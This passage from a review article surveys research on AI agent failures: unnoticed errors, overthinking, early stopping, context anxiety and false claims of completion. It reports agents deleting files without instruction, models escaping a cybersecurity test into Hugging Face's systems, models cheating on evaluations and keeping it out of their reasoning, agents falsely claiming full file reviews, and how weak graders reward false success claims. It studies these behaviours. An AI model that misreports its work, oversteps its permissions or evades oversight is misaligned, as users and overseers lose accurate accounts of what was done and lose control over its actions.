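The share of failed runs in this class is highest for some of the strongest models, at 97.0% for GPT-6 Astra and 96.4% for Claude Opus 5, compared with 69.2% for the much weaker Grok 4.3. Their share is higher because stronger models have largely stopped making other mistakes, such as updating the wrong record, and not because they recover worse. Claude Opus 5 fails less often overall, so these failures end about 32 of every 100 of its runs, compared with 59 for Grok 4.3. Li and colleagues assigned each failed run to one class based on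 visible evidence in the run's record, and they caution that the classes do not identify causes. Their figures don't separate agents that tried to recover and failed from agents that never noticed the error.

### Reasoning instead of looking

Reasoning could also make agents worse at using feedback, because a model that is good at predicting what a command will return has less reason to run it. *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) looks for this problem in about 4,000 runs by 19 models on SWE-bench Verified. It defines overthinking as relying too much on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from the environment.

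"The Danger of Overthinking" describes three patterns. An agent may keep planning and do very little. After an error, it may send several dependent actions at once, without waiting to see whether the earlier ones worked. It may also end the run based on a predicted outcome, without checking it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each run from 0 to 10, where 10 means the agent ignored the environment completely. Four experts scored 20 of the runs by hand, and their scores correlated strongly with the model's.

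The judge gave reasoning models an average score of 3.5 and other models 2.2. Cuadron and colleagues call this "nearly three times higher", but by their own averages it is about 57% higher. Each additional point was associated with 7.9 percentage points fewer solved tasks for reasoning models and 15.9 fewer for the others. These correlations are weak evidence about causes. The judge had no information about whether a run had succeeded, but it was instructed to give a 10 to an agent that declares a bug fixed without applying the fix, and such a run is bound to fail.

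The score also measures only whether an agent waits for feedback, not whether it learns from it. Under the scoring instructions, an agent that keeps applying the same failing fix gets a perfect 0 as long as it waits for the result each time. So the loops that became rarer in METR's table would not have counted as overthinking.

Within one model, though, more thinking at the time of use seems to have reduced overthinking slightly. OpenAI's o1 had an overthinking score of 2.4 at high reasoning effort and 2.8 at low effort, and it solved more tasks at high effort (29.1% against 21.0%). Switching o1 from plain-text tool calls to its native tool-call format made a much bigger difference, lowering the score from 2.4 to 1.1 and raising the share of solved tasks to 47.7%.

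Pairs of related models give mixed results. DeepSeek-R1 scored about the same as DeepSeek-V3, on which it builds, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored about the same as Qwen2.5-32B. Smaller models that had learned to imitate R1's reasoning scored higher than comparable models that had not, 6.7 against 5.0 on average. The study shows that some early reasoning models neglected their environment, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning caused this. The effect of the call format suggests that an unfamiliar way of acting played a large part. All of these models are far behind current ones.

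### A small model trained to find mistakes

If agents rarely notice their own mistakes, another model could check their work. Rahman and colleagues first tested six large models as judges, asking each to read failed runs and name the step with the first mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on software runs, naming the correct step in 26.8% of them, and GPT-5.5 did best on command-line runs, with 32.3%. Accuracy was higher on the bioinformatics runs, reaching 63.2%, but those runs averaged only about 12 steps.

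Judging whether a run had failed was easier, but the judges made different kinds of errors. About two in five of the software runs that GPT-5.5 flagged were correct, while Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two-thirds of the real failures.

They then trained Scout, a verifier with 4 billion parameters, starting from the reasoning model Qwen3-4B-Thinking. They gave Gemini 3 Flash the human labels and had it explain why each step was right or wrong. They first trained Scout to reproduce 1,904 of these explanations, then used reinforcement learning to reward it when its own verdicts matched the labels.

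The reward had to prevent a shortcut. Most steps are correct, so a verifier could approve everything. Suppose a failed run has 30 steps, 3 of them wrong. A verifier that approves all 30 identifies every correct step ($R_c = 1$) and no wrong one ($R_i = 0$). The average of the two is 0.5, which is a good reward for no work. Rahman and colleagues used the product instead,

$$r = 0.7\,R_c R_i + 0.3\,g,$$

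where $g$ is 1 if the verdict on the whole run is right and 0 otherwise. Blanket approval of a failed run now earns nothing. A verifier that finds 2 of the 3 wrong steps and approves 24 of the 27 correct ones earns $0.7 \times 0.89 \times 0.67 + 0.3 \approx 0.71$.

Scout located first mistakes more accurately than the large models on runs it had not seen in training and on the bioinformatics tasks, which its training left out. Scout can also improve an agent's results without changing the agent. The agent attempts a task several times, Scout estimates the probability that each run is correct, and the harness keeps the run with the highest estimate. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, with five runs per task, this raised success from 81.8% for a single run to 90.2%. The gains were smaller on SWE-bench Verified (75.6% to 78.0%) and on the bioinformatics tasks (50.1% to 53.2%).

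Some of the improvement comes from having several runs to choose from. When Gemini 3.1 Pro chose among the same Terminal-Bench runs, the success rate was 84.3%. The benchmark has only 89 tasks, so Scout's lead is about five tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, Scout beat Gemini 3 Flash by about three tasks in 500. Most of Scout's training runs came from Terminal-Bench. If they included attempts at the same tasks, familiarity may explain part of its larger gain there.

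Still, a small model with the right practice matched or beat models many times its size at checking agents' work. General ability evidently isn't enough to master this skill, and a modest number of human labels can teach much of it. Scout had one advantage, because it could learn what these labellers count as a mistake, while the large models had only a written definition. A large model trained on the same labels might well do better than Scout, so the result doesn't show that scale is useless. Scout also chooses between finished runs and discards the bad ones, which is different from an agent recovering from a mistake during a run.

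### Training agents to recover

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Recovery*, tested recovery directly in agents that operate a desktop computer. They collected 619 failed runs from six agents and located the root error in each. Then they restored the computer to its state between 0 and 25 steps after the error, gave an agent the task and the history so far, and let it continue without warning it about the error.

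In one failed run, the user asked for his usual order from a salad restaurant. Kimi K3 failed to open the order history at step 3 but carried on. The error became visible only at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it was done. Of the errors the researchers annotated, 78% surfaced three or more steps after they occurred, with a median of 17. The agents could see only their latest 20 screenshots, so by the time an error had consequences, they often could no longer see the screenshot that would explain it.

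No agent noticed more than 44.0% of the errors at any delay, and none completed more than 25.5% of the tasks, even with three attempts per task. Kimi K3 solved 66.9% of the tasks in MyPCBench, an existing set of desktop tasks, from a clean start, but it noticed at most 18.5% of the errors in its own failed runs.

Hu and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on about 8,600 recoveries. To produce each recovery, they had the model continue from a failed run with a hint about where the error was. If it failed again, they made the hint more detailed, and if hints were not enough, a larger model took over. They kept only continuations that completed the task, and removed the hints before training so that the model would learn to find the error without help.

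After training, the model noticed 35.2% of errors in new tasks, up from 19.9%, and its average score for meeting the tasks' requirements rose from 5.0% to 16.1%. This is good evidence that practice can improve recovery, though the model still missed nearly two-thirds of the errors. It also improved on tasks without any earlier error. With three attempts at each task, it solved 24.5% of MyPCBench, up from 9.2%, and 34.9% of another benchmark, Odysseys, up from 24.1%, so part of the improvement in recovery may come from operating a computer better generally. Odysseys is the fairer test of whether the practice carries over, because the training tasks were built from MyPCBench tasks.

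Other training experiments also found gains but isolate recovery less well. Wang and colleagues included recovery in a third of the test episodes for their robot model, for example after a failed movement or when an object was hidden or missing. Training roughly doubled one of their measures of success, from 11.7% to 23.3% on short episodes and from 9.6% to 18.5% on long ones, but these figures also include episodes without recovery. In Thinkingbox, reinforcement learning on final outcomes raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 51.7% to 60.8%, but the model could have recovered more often or made fewer mistakes in the first place. *ReflectPO* (2026) points out that rewards for outcomes guide error detection only indirectly, and proposes reinforcement learning that also rewards recovery.

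Like the experiments on summaries, these show that agent-specific training helps, but none of them tested whether reasoning training would have helped too.

### When the damage is permanent

An agent can notice and understand its mistake and choose the right repair, but still be too late to undo the damage. Rahman and colleagues had a model search all 2,518 of their runs for unsafe actions. It flagged 65, mostly overwriting files, deleting data and destroying databases. The model judged that none of them was necessary for the task and that 75% were irreversible. In 97% of cases the agent had not acknowledged any risk. Such actions are rare, and the count depends on the judge. Two judges found between 3 and 14 successful runs that contained an irreversible destructive action.

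A harness can make many mistakes reversible. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's context and environment together at intervals, so the agent can return to an earlier point and continue, knowing what it tried before. If only the files were restored, the agent's context would still include edits that no longer exist. If only the context were restored, the agent would be unaware of changes still present in the files. In the paper's experiments, this method improved success with several models and harnesses.

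The method works only in an environment that the harness controls. It could have restored the deleted experiment, as long as the directory was part of the saved state, but it can't recall an email or reverse a payment that has left the system. Before actions like these, the agent has to judge the risk correctly the first time, or the harness has to stop it and ask a person.

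## Stopping before the task is done

In early stopping, an agent ends its run while the task is unfinished and it could still make progress. This doesn't include pausing to ask a person before an irreversible action, which is the right thing to do. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had to complete 81 pages of business documentation. It submitted a final answer after completing 11 pages and using 172 of its 1,715 permitted tool calls. When the harness asked it to confirm, it submitted another final answer without doing more work.

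Stopping would have been justified in this run if every remaining page had needed an approval that the agent could not obtain, or had been impossible to write. If the harness had cut the agent off after it used all 1,715 calls, the run would have counted as running out of budget rather than stopping early. If the agent had handed back to the user after page 11 by asking whether to continue, that would still have counted as early stopping unless it needed the answer to go on. An agent that completed all 81 pages and then kept revising them would have the opposite fault, which Bi and colleagues call a termination miss.

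### Two hard cases

Some agents stop with a partial result and say that it is partial. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* describes one such run.

In a 2026 study of research agents, the model qwen3.7-max had to carry out a research project in several stages. After four turns and about 65 seconds, it announced that it had completed the first stage, a hypothesis, and was ready for its next instruction. It had not written any experiment code. This was early stopping, because nothing prevented the agent from starting the next stage. Its report was accurate, so it was not a false completion claim, but telling the user what was left to do did not complete any more of the task. Stopping there would have been right only if the user had asked for just a hypothesis.

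Other agents stop because they wrongly believe they are blocked, as o1 did when it failed to find METR's "AR report" and guessed. This is also early stopping, because whether progress is possible depends on the environment, not on the agent's beliefs. But the root error is the mistaken belief, so more persistence alone might only have led o1 to repeat the same search. It would have found the document if it had questioned the file name.

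### How often agents stop early

To count early stops, researchers need to know that the agent could have continued. Liu and colleagues first had a program complete each SkillHorizon task using the same tools as the agent. This shows that the task can be completed from the start. The task may no longer be possible from the point where the agent stopped, because the agent may have wasted something it needed. The agent can make as many calls as the program did, plus a margin for mistakes.

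Five models from 2026 attempted 1,050 tasks in areas such as finance, logistics and manufacturing. The tasks came in five sizes, measured by how much text the agent exchanged with its tools. Liu and colleagues looked at failed runs that the agent had ended itself and counted those with less than a quarter of the goals completed and more than half of the allowance left. The table shows how often this happened.

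| Task size (tokens) | All five models, share of self-ended failures | All five models, share of all runs | Gemini 3.8 Flash, share of self-ended failures | GPT-5.6 Sol, share of self-ended failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64K | 2.4% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 128K | 5.2% | 2.0% | 15.9% | 1.6% |
| 256K | 15.3% | 7.5% | 36.6% | 3.0% |
| 512K | 31.4% | 18.2% | 67.3% | 16.0% |
| 1M | 54.0% | 36.3% | 83.0% | 48.1% |

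Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 92.3% of the goals in the smallest tasks, so it could do this kind of work, but it completed only 21.3% in the largest. Large tasks don't make every model stop, since Grok 4.6 still solved 52.4% of them.

*BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of patients, separates early stopping from running out of budget. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 744 (71%) ended because the agent called a "finish" tool before the required work was done, and 219 reached the limit of 150 actions. Nearly all the agents that finished early had done some of the work. The split varies by model. All 87 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's incomplete runs ended before the limit, while Inkling used all 150 actions in 54% of its runs. A larger budget might help Inkling but probably wouldn't help Gemini.

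An agent that leaves part of its budget unused may have finished or have nothing useful left to try, so unused budget does not prove that it stopped early. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), models used 64.7% of their largest budget on average, but with the budget held fixed, they did not score higher on tasks where they used more tokens.

### Five possible causes

Several explanations fit the observation that agents stop early on long tasks, but they make different predictions.

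| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Training on short exchanges that end in an answer | Agents stop at natural breaks or after a familiar amount of work. Training on longer runs delays the stop. |
| Rewards that penalise length | Agents give up on long tasks even when they would probably succeed. A smaller penalty makes this rarer. |
| A wrong estimate of the remaining budget | Agents stop near a limit they believe in. Changing the belief moves the stopping point. |
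| Losing sight of pending subgoals | Agents stop because they think they have finished. A list of open items helps. |
| A true judgment that success is unlikely | Agents stop on tasks they would have failed anyway. Making them continue gains little. |

The SkillHorizon figures provide a rough test of the first explanation. In the self-ended failures, Gemini used a median of 82% of its call allowance on the smallest tasks and 4% on the largest. If the allowance grows in proportion to task size, the largest allowance is 16 times the smallest, so Gemini made slightly fewer calls on the largest tasks, which looks like a habit of working for a certain time and then answering. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 91% of its allowance to 46%, or roughly eight times as many calls under the same assumption, so a fixed habit does not explain its early stops.

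A simple calculation shows how a length penalty could cause early stopping. Suppose training gives an agent a reward of 1 for success and subtracts $\lambda$ for every step. The agent is partway through a task, needs $n$ more steps, and has a probability $p$ of succeeding if it continues. Continuing adds $p - \lambda n$ to its expected reward, and stopping adds nothing, so training favours stopping whenever

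$$p < \lambda n.$$

With $\lambda = 0.005$, an agent that needs 40 more steps should stop if its chance of success is below 20%, and one that needs 160 more should stop if it is below 80%. An agent that overestimates how many steps remain will therefore stop too early, so the second and third causes can reinforce each other.

It is unclear whether developers' actual penalties are large enough to matter. In *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, Nolan (2026) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Amazon scientist Aditya Singhal, who both blame pressure to save computation, but neither cites an experiment. The article's best evidence is an April 2026 audit of nearly 7,000 sessions of Anthropic's Claude Code by a director at the chip company AMD, who concluded that it had become lazy. Anthropic attributed the problem to several programming issues, including an attempt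 to make the model more concise. Anthropic's account supports the length explanation, but several things had changed at once.

### Barring agents from ending the run

If agents stop too early, a harness can prevent it. OpenAI tried this in *PaperBench* (2025), in which agents try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Each agent had up to 12 hours per paper, and a model graded the results against thousands of detailed requirements across all the papers. With the basic harness, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently stopped early, claiming either that the replication was complete or that it had hit a problem it couldn't solve.

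A second harness, IterativeAgent, removed the option to end the run and prompted the model to work in small steps. The table shows the average replication scores.

| Model | Basic harness | IterativeAgent |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |

Both o1 and o3-mini did much better with the new harness, which suggests that they had misjudged their chances. But the harness removed the option to stop early and also changed the instructions, and either change could have produced the gains. Claude's result suggests that the instructions mattered, because its score fell even though it had not often stopped early and so had little to gain from losing that option. The *PaperBench* researchers suspect that the new instructions suited OpenAI's models better, and that Claude might have beaten o1 if they had only removed the option to stop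 early, but they did not test this.

More time also did little for o1 once it could no longer stop early. Extending its time limit from 12 hours to 36 raised its score from 24.4% to 26.0%. On a handful of papers that the researchers graded at intervals, its score mostly levelled off after the first hour.

A more selective harness lets the agent stop only when it can show it has finished. Liu (2026) built one in *When May an Agent Stop?* for small, artificial data tasks, such as looking up a value or comparing two dates. Before a run, someone lists what the answer must contain. When the agent tries to finish, it must link each part of its answer to a tool result, and a program checks the link and recomputes the value. If anything is missing, the run continues.

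In the main test of 22 tasks, each run started with either all or only some of the necessary evidence. When evidence was missing, agents in an ordinary harness stopped with an unsupported answer in 40 of 66 runs, compared with none of 66 in a stricter harness. But properly supported completions rose only from 92 to 97 of 132 runs. The figures suggest that every run with full evidence succeeded in both harnesses. If so, 26 of the 66 runs with missing evidence succeeded in the ordinary harness and 31 in the strict one, so preventing 40 unsupported answers led to only about five more supported completions. The strict harness allowed just three extra tool calls per run, and a larger budget might have helped more.

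The PlanBench-XL tests support the same conclusion, since telling agents to keep exploring helped most models only slightly. A harness that prevents an agent from ending the run works best when the agent knows what to do next but has not done it. *BABA-Bench* finds that agents on its tasks fail to finish mainly because they do not find a route to a solution, and preventing them from ending the run does not show them one.

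A harness can also change how often agents fail even if it doesn't prevent them from stopping early. Liu and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 50 of their finance tasks in two harnesses. It solved 9 in the main study's harness and 42 in OpenAI's Codex, and the number of failed runs that it ended itself fell from 38 to 8. The harnesses differed in tool interface, context management and the route to the model, so it is unclear which difference helped. In most of the 38 failures, the model probably did not stop very early, because it completed about 90% of the goals in this group of tasks on average.

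### Wrapping up as the context fills

The best-documented cause of early stopping is a wrong estimate of the remaining token budget. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (September 2025) reports that the model, running in the company's coding agent Devin, took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it estimated that its context window was nearly full, even with plenty of room left. It consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, and its wrong estimates were very precise. Developers call this behaviour context anxiety.

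Reminders at the start of the conversation were not enough, so Cognition repeated them at the end. It worked better to turn on a version of the model with a 1-million-token window but cap its use at 200,000 tokens. The model then behaved normally, apparently because it believed it had plenty of space. This fix comes close to changing only the model's belief about its space, and it fits the third explanation well. However, Cognition gives no rates, and the larger window may have changed the model's behaviour in other ways.

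Anthropic reports the same problem in its own long coding runs in a post on harnesses for building applications. Compaction, which shortens the history but keeps the same agent running, was not enough for Sonnet 4.5, which could still stop early. Anthropic's engineers made the harness clear the context entirely and start a new agent with a written handover. This worked, but it added cost and delay, and the new agent had only the handover to work from.

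When Anthropic ran its later model Claude Opus 4.5 in the same harness, the behaviour was gone and the resets were no longer needed, though the post on building applications says only that Opus 4.5 "largely removed" the behaviour. The change must therefore have come from the model. But the two models differ in many ways, and Anthropic does not say whether reasoning training, agent-specific training or something else caused the change.

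Some newer models still act as though context space were scarce. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) gave models a tool for compacting their own context and measured how full the context was when they first used the tool. Kimi first compacted at a median of about 84% of its budget when instructed to consider compacting only at 85%, and at 29% without that instruction. DeepSeek, which had a larger budget, went from 83% to 40%. Only the instruction changed, so the difference can be attributed to it, but the result concerns summarising too early rather than stopping. Compacting early may also be partly sensible, since a shorter context takes less compute to process.

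A wrong estimate of the budget cannot explain every early stop. In the run with 81 pages, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped before its context had filled even once, with 90% of its tool calls left. In *APEX-Accounting*, the harness showed the models their remaining tokens at every step, and they still left about a third of the largest budget unused.

### When giving up is a good guess

In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) studied giving up in a simpler setting. They asked six reasoning models to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so 12 disks need 4,095. All the solutions fitted within the models' output limits. The researchers used a panel of models to check the reasoning for statements that the solution would be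 too long.

The share of failures in which a model gave up for this reason ranged from 5.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 73.4% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. The rate was only 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that caused Cognition so much trouble, so how often a model gives up on puzzles is a poor predictor of how it behaves as an agent.

Igbinedion and colleagues attribute this behaviour to bad estimates. Models that expressed concern about length overestimated the tokens required by about 24%, while the others underestimated by 19%. But the researchers asked for the estimates after the models had answered. A model that has just called a puzzle too long may give a high estimate to match, so the high estimate could result from giving up rather than cause it.

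In a more informative experiment, they trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, on correct solutions whose reasoning contained no such worries. The solutions covered only even numbers of disks, and the test used odd numbers. They trained a second copy with the same settings and amount of data, but drew from all correct solutions, including those with worries in their reasoning.

| Disks | Worry about length, before → after | Solved before training | Solved after training without worried solutions | Solved after training on all correct solutions |
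|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% → 2% | 96.7% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| 5 | 28% → 12% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 46.7% |
| 7 | 63% → 34% | 3.3% | 6.7% | 0.0% |

With five disks, filtering out worried solutions raised the number of solved puzzles from 14 to 25 out of 30. With seven disks, it reduced the worry by almost half, but the model solved only two puzzles instead of one. The model usually could not solve the seven-disk puzzles with or without the worry, as the last explanation predicts. The same behaviour can therefore be a mistake on a moderately difficult task and a fair judgment on a harder one.

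This was reasoning training. It shows that the right reasoning examples can make a model give up less often, but that training on correct answers alone may not help and can even lower accuracy.

### Whether more thinking helps

No study seems to have run the same model on the same agent tasks with more and less thinking and counted how often it stops early. METR's counts for GPT-4 and o1 cannot settle the question because the two models also differed in harness and training.

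The *PaperBench* results suggest that reasoning at length neither causes agents to finish early nor prevents it. The reasoning models o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 often finished early, but so did GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which don't reason at length. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the only model that usually kept going, has no thinking mode. *PaperBench* also reports that models could write good plans with many steps and then fail to carry them out. More thinking improves the plan, so it doesn't address that failure.

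Longer thinking can also replace early stops with runs that exhaust the token budget. Saeidi and colleagues excluded thinking models from their study of small open models because reasoning used so many tokens that the agents reached the limit. Counting only early stops would make such a model look more persistent, although it finished no more tasks.

### The cost of persistence

Agent-specific training changes how long agents persist. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares copies of a model trained on recorded command-line runs of different lengths, labelled 4K to 16K. The 4K copy gave up too easily, and persistence was most useful at about 12K. This fits the idea that models learn from their training data how long a task should take.

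The 16K copy was the best at recovering when a task required it, but it also kept working when it should have stopped. In one task, it often wrote a working web scraper, noticed a small formatting problem, and broke the scraper while trying to fix it. In another, the 8K copy succeeded in five of eight attempts with an average of 13 steps, while the 16K copy succeeded in three of eight with an average of 23. A difference of two successes could easily be luck, but the 16K copy's successful runs were also longer on average than the 12K copy's, at 12.7 steps compared with 10.8.

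An agent that tries to get around every obstacle may waste steps or, more seriously, exceed its instructions. Nolan reports that several developers complained in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 had deleted files without being told to. One of them, who had loosened the usual safety restrictions, said an agent running the Sol version worked alone for more than an hour and deleted almost everything on his computer before he stopped it. Nolan also describes OpenAI models that broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No experiment shows that training for persistence caused these incidents.

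GPT-5.6 Sol is also the model that stopped after 11 of 81 pages. The tasks and harnesses were different, but the same model can evidently stop too early in one setting and go too far in another. Making it more persistent in every setting could fix the early stopping but make it go too far more often.

Training on outcomes alone creates this risk. If the penalty $\lambda$ in the calculation above is zero, stopping never earns more than continuing, however small the chance of success. If every training task is solvable and needs no permission, the agent never encounters a case where stopping is correct, just as the SynTool-trained model never encountered a request it should have declined. Developers could include tasks that are impossible or require approval, and reward the agent for recognising them.

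A harness that refuses to end the run needs a similar exception. *PaperBench* could safely remove the agent's option to stop because every task was legitimate and the agent worked inside a container. An agent working in a company's live systems must be able to stop and ask for a manager's approval when it needs it.

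## False claims of completion

An agent that stops early can tell the user how far it got. If it claims to have finished, the user has no reason to look further and may discover the gap only when something that depends on the work breaks. A false completion claim is any report that a task is done when it is not. This definition leaves out intent because intent is hard to establish. *MCAIR* (2026), a paper on detecting such claims from a model's internal activity, avoids the word "deception" for the same reason. It checks whether the run completed the task and whether the final report claims that it did, and counts the report as unfaithful if it claims more than the run achieved.

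### Four runs that end in the same report

Suppose the agent in the invoice run ends with the message "The bug is fixed", but the bug is still there. At least four different runs could have led to that message.

| Case | What the agent did | What the trajectory contains |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake after checking | It ran the suite after its last edit, and all 42 tests passed. No test covers leap years, and the function still gets 31 January 2028 wrong. | A relevant check after the last edit, with a passing result |
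| Claim without checking | It made the second edit and wrote its report. | No check after the last edit |
| Claim against the evidence | It ran the suite, got "1 failed, 41 passed", and wrote its report. | A relevant check with a failing result |
| Forged result | It rewrote the December test so that it passes whatever the function returns, then ran the suite. | A passing result, and an earlier edit to the check itself |

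To tell these apart, a reader has to find the last check relevant to the claim and see whether the agent edited anything afterwards or changed the check itself. The report's exact wording also matters. If the agent never ran the tests, "The bug is fixed" is an unchecked claim, but "I ran the tests and they pass" contradicts the agent's own record.

Researchers define false claims of completion differently. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compares the agent's report with its trajectory. It counts an overclaim when the agent reports work that the trajectory shows it did not do, even if the result is correct, so the honest mistake about leap years is not an overclaim. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compares the report with the final state of the environment, so honest mistakes count. The rates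 in the two papers are therefore not comparable.

Some trajectories remain ambiguous. An agent that reports success after "1 failed, 41 passed" may have misread the line, and an agent that edits a test may have found a real fault in it. Reading the last step doesn't help much, because Rahman and colleagues found that it usually looks correct even in failed runs.

The model's written reasoning sometimes shows whether a false claim was a mistake. If the model writes that the December test still fails and that it will report success anyway, it has not misread the result. But many models never write such a sentence, and its absence proves little. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model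 evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model tested tried to cheat some of the time, with no clear trend by capability, and that neither the models' own accounts nor their written reasoning reliably revealed the cheating.

### When claiming success pays

Training can produce false claims without anyone intending it. Suppose developers train an agent by reinforcement learning, and the grader checks only the final report or runs a test that misses some faults. The agent makes several attempts at a hard task and fails most of them, admitting failure in some of the failed attempts and claiming success in others. Some of the false claims pass the grader and receive the same reward as real successes. GRPO then reinforces those claims, and makes the admissions less probable if they scored below the group's average. After many updates, the agent claims success more often when it has failed.

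A small calculation shows how good the grader has to be. Suppose it catches a false claim with probability $q$. A false claim that passes earns 1, one that the grader catches earns 0, and an honest admission earns $r$. A false claim then earns $1-q$ on average, so claiming beats admitting whenever

$$1 - q > r, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q < 1 - r.$$

If admissions earn nothing, claiming pays unless the grader catches every false claim. If admissions earn 0.3, the grader has to catch at least 70% of them. Now suppose that a caught claim costs the agent a penalty $c$. Claiming earns $(1-q) - qc$ and pays only if

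$$q < \frac{1-r}{1+c}.$$

The table shows the share of false claims that the grader must catch before claiming stops being the better choice.

| Penalty for a caught claim | Admission earns 0 | Admission earns 0.3 | Admission earns 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 70% | 40% |
| 1 | 50% | 35% | 20% |
| 4 | 20% | 14% | 8% |

Penalties can therefore make up for a weak grader. With $r = 0.3$ and a grader that catches 5% of false claims, the penalty has to be at least 13 times the reward for success. But if the grader never catches a certain kind of false claim, no penalty will discourage it.

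Language models used as graders may also miss false claims of completion. Advani gave five models the records of customer-service runs and asked whether the agent had completed the task. Given one false success and one real one, the best judge rated the false one as more suspicious only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Showing the judges the full task specification did not help. They tended to trust confident closing messages, which false successes also contain. A simple classifier based on word counts and trained on labelled runs reached about 83% on tasks it had not seen.

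Advani also reports that when each flagged a tenth of all runs, the classifier caught 72% of false successes and the best judge caught 13%. This comparison understates the judge's performance. The published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's runs but about 45% of the judge's, so even a perfect judge that flagged a tenth of the runs would have caught only 22% of them. The classifier is still better, but it might not stay better as a training signal, because an agent could learn to avoid the telltale words. In a preliminary test by Advani, rewriting honest admissions in a confident style changed the verdicts of both classifiers and judges in 20–25% of cases.

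Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations for false claims. In one, the grader rewards reports that only look like success, as in the calculation. In the other, the training tasks are so easy that the model always does the work it reports. Training then never distinguishes a model that aims to finish from one that aims to say it has finished, and the difference appears only later, on more tedious work. A better grader would help in the first case, but in the second it would have no false claims to catch until the developers added harder tasks. Smyth and colleagues did not test either explanation, though they note that OpenAI blamed false claims by its model o3 on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

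### How often agents misreport their work

Nolan's July 2026 Fortune article on models that cut corners relays a story from the computer scientist Stuart Russell about a user who gave Claude Code 80 files to review and fix. The agent reported that it had dealt with all 80 and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11. The article draws on several sources rather than a single study: this second-hand account, the AMD director's audit of Claude Code, a statement by OpenAI about its Codex agent, and interviews. None of them gives a rate for false claims of completion.

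Two months later, Smyth and colleagues published a test of almost the same situation. They asked agents to review sets of files for five purposes: planning a software team's work, vetting mathematical proofs, auditing a billing service for security, checking an infrastructure configuration, and deciding whether a payments service was ready for release. Every set fit within the models' context windows, all the tools worked, and the prompt asked the agent to explain what its review had covered. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's context. A model then judged whether the agent's report claimed a complete review, admitted a gap, or didn't mention the gap.

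| Model | Incomplete reviews | False claim of a complete review (share of incomplete) | Gap not mentioned (share of incomplete) | Misleading reports (share of all runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 36% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 39% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58% | 8% | 40% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 40% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 9% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 56% |
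| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 63% | 22% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 62% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82% | 34% | 56% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% | 85% |

The last column is calculated from the published counts. Each model made 100 runs except Gemini, which refused the three code reviews and made 40. Overall, 68% of reviews were incomplete, and 80% of those produced a misleading report. Grok rarely claimed outright that its review was complete, but it usually didn't mention that it was incomplete. A user who had asked for every file to be reviewed would probably not notice the difference between that omission and a false claim.

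The reports also concealed real defects, which Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files. Agents that had read something from every file missed 32% of the defects, while agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58%. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their users knew that the review was partial. Agents almost never reported a defect unless they had read the lines that revealed it.

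These rates apply to demanding reviews, not to agent work in general. Smyth and colleagues designed the file sets to require thorough reading, because simpler sets did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the scenarios mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have affected its ranking.

Advani searched the closing messages of 1,730 failed runs in tau2-bench for phrases that claim success or admit failure. In this simulation, agents handle requests from airline, retail and telecom customers, and a program compares the final database with the correct one. The agent claimed success in 45% of failed airline runs and just under half of failed retail runs. Because most runs succeeded, this amounts to about one in ten of all airline and retail runs. The method can't distinguish an agent that did nothing from one that cancelled the wrong booking and sincerely reported a cancellation.

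In AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, agents record success or failure in a database when they finish, so nobody has to interpret their wording to tell which they claimed. Advani left out agent designs that always record success and found that agents claimed success in 76% of the remaining failed runs with such a record. The models were much older, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3. The rate of false claims was 88% on the easiest tasks and 70% on the hardest. On the easiest tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had made 23 calls on average, compared with 37 for those that admitted failure.

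### Forged results

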